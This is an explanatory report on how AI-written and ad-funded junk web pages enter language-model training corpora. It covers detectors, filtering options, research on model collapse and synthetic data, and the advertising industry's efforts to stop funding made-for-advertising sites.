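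Error rates also vary by type of site. Among pages with some English, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 12.9% in the most-linked tier, compared with 9.0% in a middle tier. The most-linked sites also have the least AI text to remove. Binoculars made more mistakes than Open Pangram on .gov and .edu pages but fewer on .com pages. A developer could require a higher score before deleting a page, but the filter would then miss more AI text.

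It is harder to say how well detectors work on text from 2026 models. He and Govindan found that Binoculars misses much of it. Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of 258 texts that people had co-written with recent models, but those were essays and scientific texts. Pangram's paid detector makes very few false alarms, and it caught 70.8% of the non-English texts.

Scoring a whole crawl would also take a lot of computing time or money. An average crawl has 1.59 billion pages with enough text to score. Open Pangram processed 30.1 texts a second on the set-up Visokay's group used, so one crawl would take about 14,700 hours. Pangram's paid service cost He and Govindan about 7.6 cents a page, and at that price one crawl would cost about $120 million.

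A sensible developer would run the detector last. If 8.7% of a crawl survives FineWeb's rules, as in the rebuilt pipeline, about 186 million of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl would remain. Open Pangram could score those in roughly 1,700 hours, while the paid service would still cost about $14 million before any discount. FineWeb-Edu's classifier took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for 96 crawls, or about 60 hours each. Anyone who can afford to train a large model can afford to run the free detector, so its accuracy is the bigger obstacle.

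Judging whole sites would reduce the errors, as He and Govindan showed, but their method needs 15 usable pages from a site, and most sites in their sample had fewer. Filtering with even a perfect detector of AI text would remove good AI-written pages and keep junk written by people.

### Links, ad code and lists of sites

Developers can also filter pages by their links. When Li's team kept only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, the model scored 26.1, compared with 27.5 without that filter, which shows that link counts are a poor guide to quality in general. They might still help with a crawl full of AI articles, since the least-linked sites have more than twice as much AI text as the most-linked ones. The experiment didn't test this because its data ended before 2023.

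Ad code is a more direct clue to why a page exists. Common Crawl's archive includes each page's raw code, which often contains ad tags, the short scripts that request ads from an ad service. FineWeb's software extracts the article from this code and then discards the code. C4 could not use it because C4 was built from Common Crawl's plain-text files, which omit it.

Penedo's team describe no step in the FineWeb pipeline that uses ad tags, and Li's team describe none for DCLM. The FineWeb paper also summarises how developers filtered ten earlier public corpora, including C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The summary includes language checks, deduplication, word rules, perplexity and classifiers, but no filter based on ad code or on the ad industry's lists of made-for-advertising domains. Companies with private pipelines may use such signals without saying so.

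Deleting every page with ads would remove a large share of the text, including many newspapers. Deleting only pages with AdSense would be little better, because many human-written sites use it too.

The ratio of ads to text might work better, since a high ratio is roughly what defines a made-for-advertising site, but Common Crawl doesn't record it reliably. It stores the code that a server sends and doesn't run it in a browser, so a single script could stand for one ad or for thirty. Arbitrage sites also often show no ads to visitors who arrive directly, as crawlers do.

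The AdSense account IDs in the code look more useful to me. Once somebody has confirmed that the site about eggs is a content farm, a program could find its owner's 17 other sites by searching the archive for the ID. IDs would also help detectors with small sites. A six-page site is too small for He and Govindan's method, but three such sites with the same ID have 18 pages in total, which is enough to judge their owner.

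Sharing an AdSense ID isn't suspicious in itself, since a small publisher may run two honest blogs. The method also misses every AI-written site that earns money without AdSense.

Lists of known junk sites would be the easiest signal to add. FineWeb already uses a blocklist of addresses to remove adult sites, so a developer would only need to extend it. But NewsGuard's list probably covers only a small fraction of AI content farms, and lists of made-for-advertising domains would mostly contain arbitrage sites, which crawlers probably collect less often.

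A developer could test whether an ad-based filter improves a model with relatively little compute. Penedo's team trained more than 70 small models to choose FineWeb's filters, using an estimated 80,000 H100 hours, or about 1,100 hours per model. The test would take a few more such models, including at least one trained on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random.

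## What models learn from junk and AI-written text

Most filters would let the content farm's article about coffee stains into a training corpus. Along with thousands of similar articles, it could harm a model in three ways. The model could learn false or shallow content, for example that vinegar is safe on wool. It could learn the articles' uniform style. It could also lose rare knowledge, such as a textile chemist's warning about one kind of dye, if the articles crowd out the few pages that contain it.

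### Training on junk posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether shallow text makes a model worse at unrelated tasks. They used about a million public posts from Twitter (now X) and defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the quality definition, a language model picked out superficial or sensational posts, and its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

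The researchers continued pretraining four finished models on the posts, using about 1.2 million tokens of each kind for the engagement version. They then gave each model a short round of instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers, and tested it.

The researchers measured the damage with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The junk groups did worse by more than 0.3 on reasoning and on understanding long texts, but these estimates are uncertain because each group had only four models.

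The researchers also trained one model, Llama 3 8B, on different mixtures of junk and control posts, using the engagement definition:

| Junk share of the posts | School science questions, with reasoning | Finding common words in a long text | Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 91.8 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 83.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 83.3 | 68.6 |
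| 50% | 69.3 | 61.8 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 62.7 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 52.3 | 88.8 |

With 20% junk, the model did almost as well as with none. Most of the harm came when at least half the posts were junk, a much larger share than one would expect in a filtered corpus. Even the control posts lowered the science score by five points, so part of the damage came from training on tweets of any kind. Under the quality definition, mixing in 20% control posts brought the science score back to the control level.

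The junk-trained model often answered without reasoning first. That would be expected after training on very short posts, and it may not carry over to content farms, whose articles often have a thousand words. But length doesn't explain all of the decline, since the science score fell by 16.6 points when the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, compared with 10 points by length alone.

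The damage was also hard to undo. Instruction tuning with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk contained still left the model 17.3 points below the original on the science questions. But the models were trained on the junk after all their other pretraining, whereas a content farm's pages would be scattered through a whole corpus. Xing and colleagues say it is an open question whether other kinds of web text have similar effects.

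### When junk text helps

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models can learn more from unfiltered than filtered text. They took a random 670-million-token sample of raw Common Crawl text from before 2023 and made five filtered versions. The strictest, which used DCLM's full pipeline, kept 2.1% of the tokens. They trained models of various sizes on each version, going over the same text many times.

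The smallest models did best when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) eventually did best when trained on the raw sample. The raw sample helped them predict the next token more accurately, even in a test set of educational pages. A large model trained repeatedly on the most strictly filtered version soon has little left to learn from it, while the raw sample contains almost 50 times as much text.

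The researchers then added junk text, made by shuffling the words of extra web pages, in amounts up to eight times the size of the sample. Given enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages than without them at every amount except the largest. Shuffled pages still contain information about which words tend to appear together, such as "France" and "Paris".

Filters are still useful today despite these results. Mohri and colleagues project that raw Common Crawl would beat RefinedWeb's filter only after about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. With less computing power, training on junk leaves less time for better text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training models on 21 billion tokens each. Models trained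 on pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 4 or 5 averaged 11.8 across 12 benchmarks, while those trained on pages scored 0 or 1 averaged 8.8.

Adding bad text to training data does much less harm than replacing good text with it. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) describes GPT-2 models trained on web text plus varying amounts of incorrect text. When the amount of clean text stayed the same, adding incorrect text raised the models' error on clean test data only slightly.

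### Well-written mistakes

Mohri and colleagues expect well-written false text to be more harmful than gibberish. A large model can distinguish shuffled pages from ordinary ones, so it can learn to predict each kind separately. But if enough fluent pages say that Copenhagen is the capital of France, the model can't distinguish them from the correct pages and will learn the wrong answer.

To see how common such pages are, the researchers searched the raw crawl for pages related to questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. A language model then judged whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics, the averages were 2.80 and 0.23.

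Exam subjects are an easy case, because many people write careful pages about them and few profit from getting them wrong. The balance could be much worse for questions about which carpet cleaner to buy or whether a cheap supplement works. The sample also predates most AI-written text, and Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether that text will do harm.

So the stain article probably does little damage to a model's general ability. It is more likely to teach a specific mistake, especially if a hundred other sites repeat the same advice and hardly any pages correct it.

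### How rare facts disappear

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can follow when models train on the output of earlier models.

Suppose 1,000 pages give advice about stains, and only one includes the chemist's warning about the dye. A model learns exactly how common each piece of advice is, then writes 1,000 new pages, picking the advice for each at random in those proportions. The next model trains only on the new pages, and so on.

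On average, one of the model's 1,000 pages will contain the warning, but the chance that none does is (1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the next model isn't trained on the warning and can't pass it on. If the warning survives, it may appear on two or three pages, which makes it more likely to survive the next round, though it can still vanish later.

| Pages with the advice at the start | Chance it is gone after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
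|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 in 1,000 | under 0.1% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 in 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Averaged over many runs of the experiment, the number of pages with the warning stays at one, because a few runs with several copies balance the many with none.

Whether the warning survives depends on how many pages contain it, so a bigger corpus doesn't protect it by itself. If one page in a billion contains it and the model writes a billion new pages, the chance of losing it in the first round is still 37%.

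Eventually every piece of advice except one disappears, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this takes a very long time in a large corpus. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse. Rare facts disappear first, however, and the researchers expect some to be lost, though they can't say how many or how fast.

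*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes this kind of loss in medicine. In one part of the study, researchers trained GPT-2 on 5,000 radiology reports, then for four rounds on reports it had generated itself. They also tested whether mixing in real reports preserves variety. The disappearance of rare illnesses from the reports would matter much more to doctors than a small drop in average quality.

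### The dispute over model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model write a continuation of every passage, trained a fresh copy on those continuations, and repeated the process for several rounds.

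The model's perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28 (lower is better). By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was minor.

The damage depends partly on how the model picks its words. Shumailov's team used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards unusual wording. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos repeated this kind of experiment with several methods in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025). With beam search, the perplexity of SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, rose from 13 to 89 in nine rounds. When the model picked words at random according to its own probabilities, perplexity rose only from 13 to 15. Developers rarely use beam search for open-ended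 writing, so the most dramatic results are weak evidence about chatbot text on the web.

The larger objection is that new text adds to old text instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of small models on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose when each model's output replaced the previous training data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data.

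They explain the difference with a simple linear model in which every round introduces an error of the same size. If new data replaces old data, the errors add up in full. If all the data accumulates, the text from round *i* is only 1/*i* of the corpus, and its error is multiplied by 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. In an intermediate case, the corpus grows but contains only synthetic text, meaning text that a model wrote. Each round's error is then multiplied by 1/*i* instead, and the total grows slowly without limit.

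| What happens to the data | Relative error after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New synthetic text replaces everything | 10 | 100 |
| The corpus grows but is all synthetic | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Synthetic text joins the original text | at most 1.55 | at most 1.63 |

The last row is closest to how developers work, because corpora such as FineWeb pool crawls from many years. In the stain example, the chemist's page would stay in the corpus, so the warning could never disappear completely.

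However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in the language experiments, so those experiments show little about whether models lose the variety of human writing. In the same experiment with a model that generates faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the model stopped producing details such as glasses. Average error can also look acceptable while rare details disappear.

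Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues were much more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), arguing that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can cause collapse. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues report in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) that the share was as low as 1% in an experiment with a 124-million-parameter model.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as collapse. Suppose 80% of human-written pages about coffee stains recommend cold water, and 90% of AI-written pages do. A model that trains on a mixture with 1% AI-written pages will settle on 80.1%, and more text in the same mixture won't remove the 0.1-point error. This model has collapsed if collapse means that synthetic text leaves a lasting error, but not if it means that the error keeps growing with each round of training. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28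 papers on the subject.

Later theory supports the view that the source of the text matters more than whether a machine wrote it. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can avoid collapse even if it trains only on another model's output, as long as the other model learns from stable sources. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) uses equations for the spread of disease to predict that damage nearly levels off when only part of the data is synthetic, but keeps growing when all of it is.

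### Experiments with web text

Kang's team, mostly at Meta, ran the experiment closest to real pretraining. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text, either by rephrasing Common Crawl pages or by writing new textbook chapters from keywords and outlines based on such pages.

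With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was about 30%.

Adding textbook-style text to web training data gave mixed results. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on one third textbooks overtook one trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one trained on two thirds textbooks did worse than the web-only model. For small models and small amounts of data, the best share of textbooks was often under 5%. The advantage of the one-third mixture also seemed to shrink as models grew.

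The unfiltered baseline gave synthetic text an advantage in the comparison. Rephrasing a messy page also cleans it, so an ordinary filter may have achieved some of the same gain. The study covered only one round, so it can't rule out losses that build up over generations.

Other recent experiments also mostly suggest that moderate shares of synthetic data are safe. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters stayed within 3% of their baseline performance with up to 20% synthetic data. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), most question-answering scores in an experiment at the 200-billion-token scale peaked with about 75 billion tokens of synthetic text and fell when more was added.

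It is less clear whether larger models handle synthetic data better. *Characterizing Model Behavior* found that they tolerated about twice as much of it as smaller models. But *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) reports that when 90% of the text came from a weak model, larger models were harmed more at small and medium amounts of training, apparently because they learned the weak model's errors more thoroughly. Both findings could be right if size helps when the share of synthetic text is low and hurts when it is very high. The largest model in the second test had only 51 million parameters, so that test is a poor guide to current systems.

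AI text made up about a quarter of the crawled pages that Visokay and colleagues studied in August 2026, and a much smaller share of corpora that pool text from many years. Models mostly did well in experiments with shares of synthetic text in this range. But the researchers in those experiments knew which text was synthetic, and web corpora don't label it.

Drayson and colleagues trained small models on mixtures of human and synthetic text for nine rounds, without using labels to show which text was synthetic. Training on everything made the models gradually worse. They then trained an AI-text detector and sampled training passages at random, favouring those that looked human. This prevented the decline and, with equal amounts of human and synthetic text, worked better than training on the human text alone.

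A detector could therefore be more useful for weighting pages than for deleting them, since a single mistake would matter less. But the text in this experiment came from GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and detectors may be less accurate on articles from the latest models.

### Why developers train on AI text on purpose

Developers already add a lot of AI-written text to their training data. Niklaus and colleagues cite a project that rephrased two trillion tokens of web text and several recent models that used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. For their own test, they used a 1-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages in different formats, then mixed the results in equal parts with high-scoring FineWeb pages.

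| Training text | Average score on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Cosmopedia, AI-generated text alone | 10.3 |
| High-scoring FineWeb pages alone | 11.8 |
| DCLM, filtered web text alone | 13.8 |
| FineWeb pages plus rewrites as tutorials | 14.3 |
| FineWeb pages plus rewrites as FAQs | 14.5 |
| FineWeb pages plus rewrites as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| FineWeb pages plus rewrites as maths problems | 15.3 |

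Half the text in each of the last four rows is synthetic, yet all four score higher than the best filtered web text. The benchmarks include maths and table questions, which may give rewrites in those formats an advantage. Using a bigger model for the rewriting didn't help much, and the maths rewrites from a 27-billion-parameter model scored 14.8.

Researchers disagree about whether the pages being rewritten need to be good. *BeyondWeb* (2025) concludes that rewriting good pages works better than rewriting poor ones. Niklaus and colleagues found that the quality of the rewritten pages matters little if the other half of the training mixture is good. If they are right, developers could turn the content farm's stain article into useful training text.

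This is the strongest evidence that AI-written text isn't inherently bad for models. But a developer's synthetic text differs from a content farm's output in ways that affect the result.

Developers know which of their training text is synthetic, so they can test different amounts and drop it if scores fall, whereas nobody chooses how much content-farm text ends up in a crawl. Developers also usually generate synthetic text from a varied sample of real pages and ask the model to keep the information in those pages. Content-farm owners choose subjects that will attract visitors, so a hundred farms may publish the same advice on removing a stain. If that advice is a guess, training on a hundred copies of it can have the same effect on a model as training on strong evidence.

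Some farm text resembles the synthetic text in these experiments. Sites that rewrite newspaper stories use a careless version of rephrasing. Search farms that turn popular search phrases into articles use something like Kang's textbook method, which also starts from keywords. But the textbook prompts included instructions to be accurate and explain things clearly, while the exposed instructions for AutoBait's slideshow articles were to shock readers, with no mention of accuracy. Farm articles written from keywords are probably more harmful than Kang's textbooks, which already hurt models when used in large amounts.

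### Learning a uniform style

Readers often complain about "slop", a word that covers style as well as substance. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) lists common complaints, including overused words, little information per sentence, and answers written as lists. Slop is hard to measure because people apply the term differently. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Cohen's kappa for pairs of judges ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, so they agreed little, if at all, beyond chance. *SlopBench* avoids the problem by counting repeated or inflated patterns in 19,928 texts from 18 models. The counts allow comparisons between models but don't show where the patterns come from.

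Training on AI text can narrow a model's style. In the experiments where Drayson and colleagues trained each round only on the previous model's text, SmolLM2's score for varied wording fell from 83 to 24 in nine rounds under one common setting for picking words. The score stayed at about 91 when the model picked words according to its unaltered probabilities. Human text scored 89. The settings that chatbot companies choose may therefore affect how varied their chatbots' text on the web is.

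*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests that the number of different models also matters, because diversity across models reduces knowledge collapse, a continuous narrowing of ideas. A web full of text from many unrelated models would then be less harmful than one full of text from a single popular chatbot.

A chatbot's style is weak evidence about its pretraining data, because developers also shape style in later stages of training. If the judges in those stages like tidy lists and cheerful summaries, a model could learn to produce them even if its pretraining data contained no AI-written text.

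### Fingerprints of the filters

Pretraining data leaves recognisable marks on a model's writing, including marks from the filters applied to that data. In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small model to identify which corpus a passage came from. C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb all come from Common Crawl and went through similar filters, yet the classifier picked the right one 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. With only C4 and FineWeb, it was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% on the same task.

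The datasets differ in format, vocabulary and subject matter. For example, DCLM's text extraction often puts a blank line between sentences, and FineWeb-Edu is full of science lessons. The differences between C4 and FineWeb are subtler. Removing lists, line breaks and similar formatting cut the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 72%, and a method that only counts words still reached 63%. When GPT-4o mini rewrote each passage, accuracy fell to between 66% and 83%, depending on how freely it could change the text.

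Mansour and Heckel then generated random text from models trained on DCLM, RefinedWeb or FineWeb-Edu. The classifier, trained only on the original corpora, identified the right corpus 89.15% of the time. Models therefore reproduce a corpus's patterns, including accidental ones such as extra blank lines. A later version of the paper, *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, adds that these patterns can make models perform worse on text from other corpora.

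If a filter favours tidy explanatory prose, as DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's seem to, models trained on the text it keeps will probably write more prose like that. Some of their text will end up on the web, where the next filter may favour it. Each step is plausible, but no experiment has tested the whole loop.

The same technique can estimate the mix of sources a model was trained on by classifying its random output. This could help outsiders learn something about training data that companies keep secret, but only for sources distinct enough for a classifier to recognise.

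### Has anyone traced a model's behaviour to ad-funded pages?

No published study seems to have done this, though two experiments come close. Xing's team used text that people had written to attract attention, but it came from a social network and the team didn't sort it by who earned money from it. Niklaus and colleagues compared high-scoring and low-scoring ordinary web pages, but both groups probably include ad-funded pages.

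*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) examines something closer to content farms. The researchers collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 search questions and used language models to produce competing pages. Some were polished versions of existing results, like a content farm's pages, and others imitated deliberate abuse. But the study tests what happens when an AI system looks up these pages to answer a question, not when a model is trained on them.

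A direct test would need a claim that appears almost only on ad-funded sites. The 18 linked sites with 290,000 posts about eggs would be a good place to find one. Researchers could pick statements that many of the posts repeat and other sources don't, then train two small models on the same crawl, one with the posts and one without. If only the first model repeats the statements, it learned them from the ad-funded pages. If some of the posts are already in an open corpus, researchers could also question models trained on it, but that evidence would be weaker because the same statements might appear elsewhere in the corpus.

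## How the ad industry tries to stop funding junk sites

Ads on junk sites seldom sell anything, so advertisers have a reason to stop buying them even if they never think about training data. The ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) examined $123 million that 21 large companies spent on web ads. Made-for-advertising (MFA) sites received 15% of the money and 21% of the impressions. If the same share held across the web, advertisers worldwide were paying these sites about $10 billion a year.

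Ad companies have since adopted or tightened several kinds of check. Few of them involve anybody reading the articles.

### Defining a made-for-advertising site

The ANA and three other trade bodies agreed on a definition in September 2023. According to the ANA's *Leading Trade Groups Define “Made For Advertising” Websites* (2023), such sites usually have some combination of five traits:

1. Ads take up a large part of the page, for example 30% or more on a desktop computer.
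2. Ads refresh rapidly, videos start by themselves, or slideshows spread an article over many pages.
3. A high percentage of visitors arrive through paid links.
4. The content is generic, and often old or copied.
5. The design is poor and comes from a template.

The definition doesn't state how many traits a site needs to qualify. According to Digiday's *MFA should stand for made for arbitrage*, the trade bodies left it loose so that each buyer could set its own limits, for instance on paid traffic. Ebiquity, a media consultancy, told The Media Leader that it uses whichever definition each client prefers (*Row over MFA label for publishers hits boiling point*).

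Specialists also disagree about particular sites. Jounce Media and DeepSee, two data firms that advised on the definition, both keep lists of MFA sites. Jounce took Reference.com off its list in October 2023 because the site had changed how it made money, but DeepSee still classed one of the site's subdomains as MFA when Adalytics checked for its 2024 study.

The five traits describe arbitrage sites better than search farms. An AI-written site about carpets could have generic articles and a templated design but avoid the label because it shows a moderate number of ads and gets its visitors free from Google.

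### Lists of good and bad sites

Advertisers can give their buying platform an exclusion list of sites where their ads must not run, or an inclusion list of the only sites where they may run. Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, reports that marketers in the 2023 study had 4,500 MFA sites on exclusion lists, but that few used inclusion lists.

Exclusion lists are always out of date. In 2026 TAG found AI slop on 11,552 domains, and the owner of a listed site can move its articles to a new address for a few dollars. An advertiser using an inclusion list doesn't pay for ads at the new address until somebody approves it.

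Advertisers don't need to use many sites, since the ANA's study suggested that 75 to 100 trusted sellers would give an advertiser access to thousands of good ones. But an advertiser has to know where its ads run before it can choose better sites. Reed Smith cites a separate ANA survey in which 39% of respondents didn't track the number of sites they used and 15% didn't know whether they tracked it.

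An inclusion list also can't help if a trusted publisher runs junk pages. Adalytics' *Does Forbes operate “made for advertising” pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?* describes the separate subdomain where Forbes kept its ad-heavy slideshows. Forbes told search engines not to index the articles there. Typing the subdomain's address led to the ordinary Forbes site, so a media buyer who checked it would have seen nothing unusual. A list that approves forbes.com may also let ads onto the subdomain.

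### Private marketplaces

A private marketplace works like an inclusion list that the seller puts together. Deals made there contain less junk. In the third quarter of 2025, MFA sites received 0.41% of private-deal spending in the ANA's sample, compared with 1.40% of open-market spending.

However, private deals made up 81.6% of all spending in the sample, or 65.2% without television. Multiplying these shares by the MFA rates suggests that between a third and just over half of the money that still reached MFA sites went through private deals.

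The label "private" can mislead buyers, because an exchange can bundle thousands of ordinary sites and sell the package as a private deal. The ANA advised companies to ask whether the sites in their deals differ at all from those on the open market. Adalytics found MFA sites in private deals, including some deals run by Sharethrough, with ads from Dell, Microsoft and Comcast.

### Proving who may sell the space

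In 2017 the *Financial Times* found sellers offering fake FT.com ad space on several exchanges. The industry's standards body, the IAB Tech Lab, introduced ads.txt that year to stop this kind of fraud.

Ads.txt is a public file on a publisher's website. Each line lists a selling platform, an account number on that platform, and whether the publisher controls the account or has authorised a reseller. The selling platforms publish a matching file, sellers.json, which links each account number to a company, though some sellers can keep their names confidential.

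Suppose an exchange offers a buyer ad space on a newspaper's site through account 123. The buyer's software checks whether the newspaper's ads.txt file authorises account 123 on that exchange, then looks up the account's owner in sellers.json. If the newspaper hasn't listed the account, the software can skip the bid.

Ads.txt files list who may sell a site's ad space, but they don't restrict what the site publishes. The owner of the 18 sites about eggs could write a valid one in a few minutes. The account numbers in the files do help investigators, though. Adalytics used them, along with shared analytics codes and page designs, to find groups of cloned websites that appeared to have the same operator.

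### Blocking before the bid

An advertiser can also pay a verification company to keep its ads off bad pages. When an exchange offers ad space, the buying platform looks up the page or site in the company's database and doesn't bid if either is flagged. In late 2023, DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Pixalate announced products for detecting or avoiding made-for-advertising (MFA) sites.

NewsGuard's list of AI content farms, which it builds with Pangram's detector, can be used in the same way. The list covers only news and information sites that somebody has already found.

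Many junk sites also pass the automated checks. After TAG's analysts accounted for whether the ads could be measured, AI slop still graded as premium more than 70% of the time. In the ANA's data, 63.3% of ads on sites outside the top 3,000 by ad spending met its standards for fraud, measurement and visibility. Excluding MFA sites lowered the figure to 60.6%, so MFA sites met the standards more often than the other sites in that group.

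Page design could be a better warning sign. TAG found that 30.0% of slop sites were templated, compared with 1.2% of clean sites. Flagging templated sites would still miss most of the slop, and many honest small businesses use templates too.

### Google's rules for publishers and search results

Google can act against a site both as an ad seller and as a search engine. Its publisher policies forbid Google ads on pages with little valuable content, or with more ads than content. Google can close the account of a publisher who breaks these rules.

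The policies don't require a person to have written the text, so a thousand fluent words about eggs with a few ads beside them would probably count as content. Google reviews a site when it applies to AdSense, but the owner can add thousands of AI-written articles later. AdSense was more common on AI-dominant sites than on others in He and Govindan's study.

Google's search rules address the problem more directly. In March 2024, Google banned "scaled content abuse", publishing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or machines wrote them. At the same time, it banned buying expired web addresses to exploit their reputation, as somebody seems to have done with CGS.org. It also banned placing other companies' pages on a trusted site to exploit that site's ranking.

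A search penalty is a serious threat to a search farm because it removes most of its visitors, but it doesn't affect an arbitrage site that buys its visitors and hides its pages from Google. Google said its own measurements showed that its 2024 changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal results by 45%. Two years later, Brown Brothers Media was still getting AI-written articles to the top of Google News.

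### Did the money leave?

The Association of National Advertisers (ANA) has reported a large fall in spending on made-for-advertising (MFA) sites since 2023. Its reports use both the average and the median, which is the figure for the middle advertiser when advertisers are ranked from lowest to highest.

| Period | Advertisers supplying data | Median share spent on MFA sites | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
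| 2023 study, no television | 21 | – | 15% |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | 23 | 2.3% | – |
| April to June 2025 | 21 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| July to September 2025 | 21 | 0.39% | 0.5% |
| October to December 2025 | 35 | – | 0.4% |
| January to March 2026 | 66 | – | 1.1% |

The best-known figure is 0.39%, which the ANA (2025) announced as the share of spending that went to made-for-advertising (MFA) sites. But it is the median of 21 advertisers, and the most exposed quarter spent between 3.3% and 27.4% of their budgets on these sites. An earlier ANA (2025) announcement compared a median of 0.8% with the 2023 average of 15%, which exaggerates the fall.

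Another problem with the averages is that the ANA counts an ad as MFA only after deducting, in order, the platforms' fees, fraudulent ads, ads that nobody could measure, and ads that people couldn't see. In the third quarter of 2025, these deductions left 39.5% of the money. MFA sites received 0.5% of the original total, or about 1.3% of what was left. For early 2026, the same calculation gives 2.5%.

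Some of the fall is due to internet-connected television, which the ANA added to its analysis in 2024 (ANA, 2024). Television has almost no MFA content and now accounts for nearly half of the spending in the sample, so including it lowers the average. Without it, the average for the third quarter of 2025 was 0.7%.

None of these corrections comes close to reversing the fall from 15% to between 0.7% and 2%. Large advertisers that tried to avoid MFA sites evidently succeeded.

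### Who is missing from the sample

The evidence is much weaker for everyone else. In 2023, 67 companies wanted to take part, but legal and other obstacles kept 46 of them from getting their own data. In the third quarter of 2025, the remaining advertisers spent $142 million, less than 0.5% of a quarter's spending in a global market that the ANA puts at $123 billion a year.

The companies that do take part are unusual because they care enough to press their suppliers for the records. They then see how much of their money went to made-for-advertising (MFA) sites, and a company that receives such a report every few months will probably block more sites than one that never checks.

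The data also come mainly from buying platforms that large advertisers use. TAG's register of these platforms, reprinted in the ANA's 2026 report, includes Google's Display & Video 360 but not Google Ads, which many small businesses use to buy space on AdSense sites. Spending could therefore have moved to small advertisers without appearing in the data. DoubleVerify's 2026 figures show a steep rise in ad requests from AI slop sites, which is consistent with such a shift, though a request is only an offer to sell ad space.

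The most recent MFA figure in the table comes from the ANA (2026), which reported that the average rose to 1.1% in the first quarter, after staying between 0.4% and 0.6% throughout 2025, and called AI slop an emerging subtype. The rise may not reflect a change in the web, because the number of advertisers supplying data nearly doubled in the same quarter and the new ones may have been less careful. In its next release, from August 2026, the ANA (2026) reported that a record 45.1% of spending reached ads that met all its standards, but gave no separate figure for MFA sites.

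### Do AI content farms count as MFA?

TAG estimated that AI slop took 1.3% to 2.4% of the ANA members' spending on the open web. The lower figure comes from Mobian's software, which evaluates individual pages, with people checking those it flagged. The higher one comes from DeepSee's classification of whole domains. Since 88% of the slop also counted as MFA, between 1.1% and 2.1% of open-web spending went to sites that were both slop and MFA.

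TAG described AI slop's share of spending as about equal to the 1.1% the ANA reported for MFA sites. That 1.1% is a share of spending that includes television, and without television it rises to about 2.1%. AI slop may therefore account for anything from half to nearly all of the MFA spending in the sample. The comparison is rough because the two analyses count spending differently.

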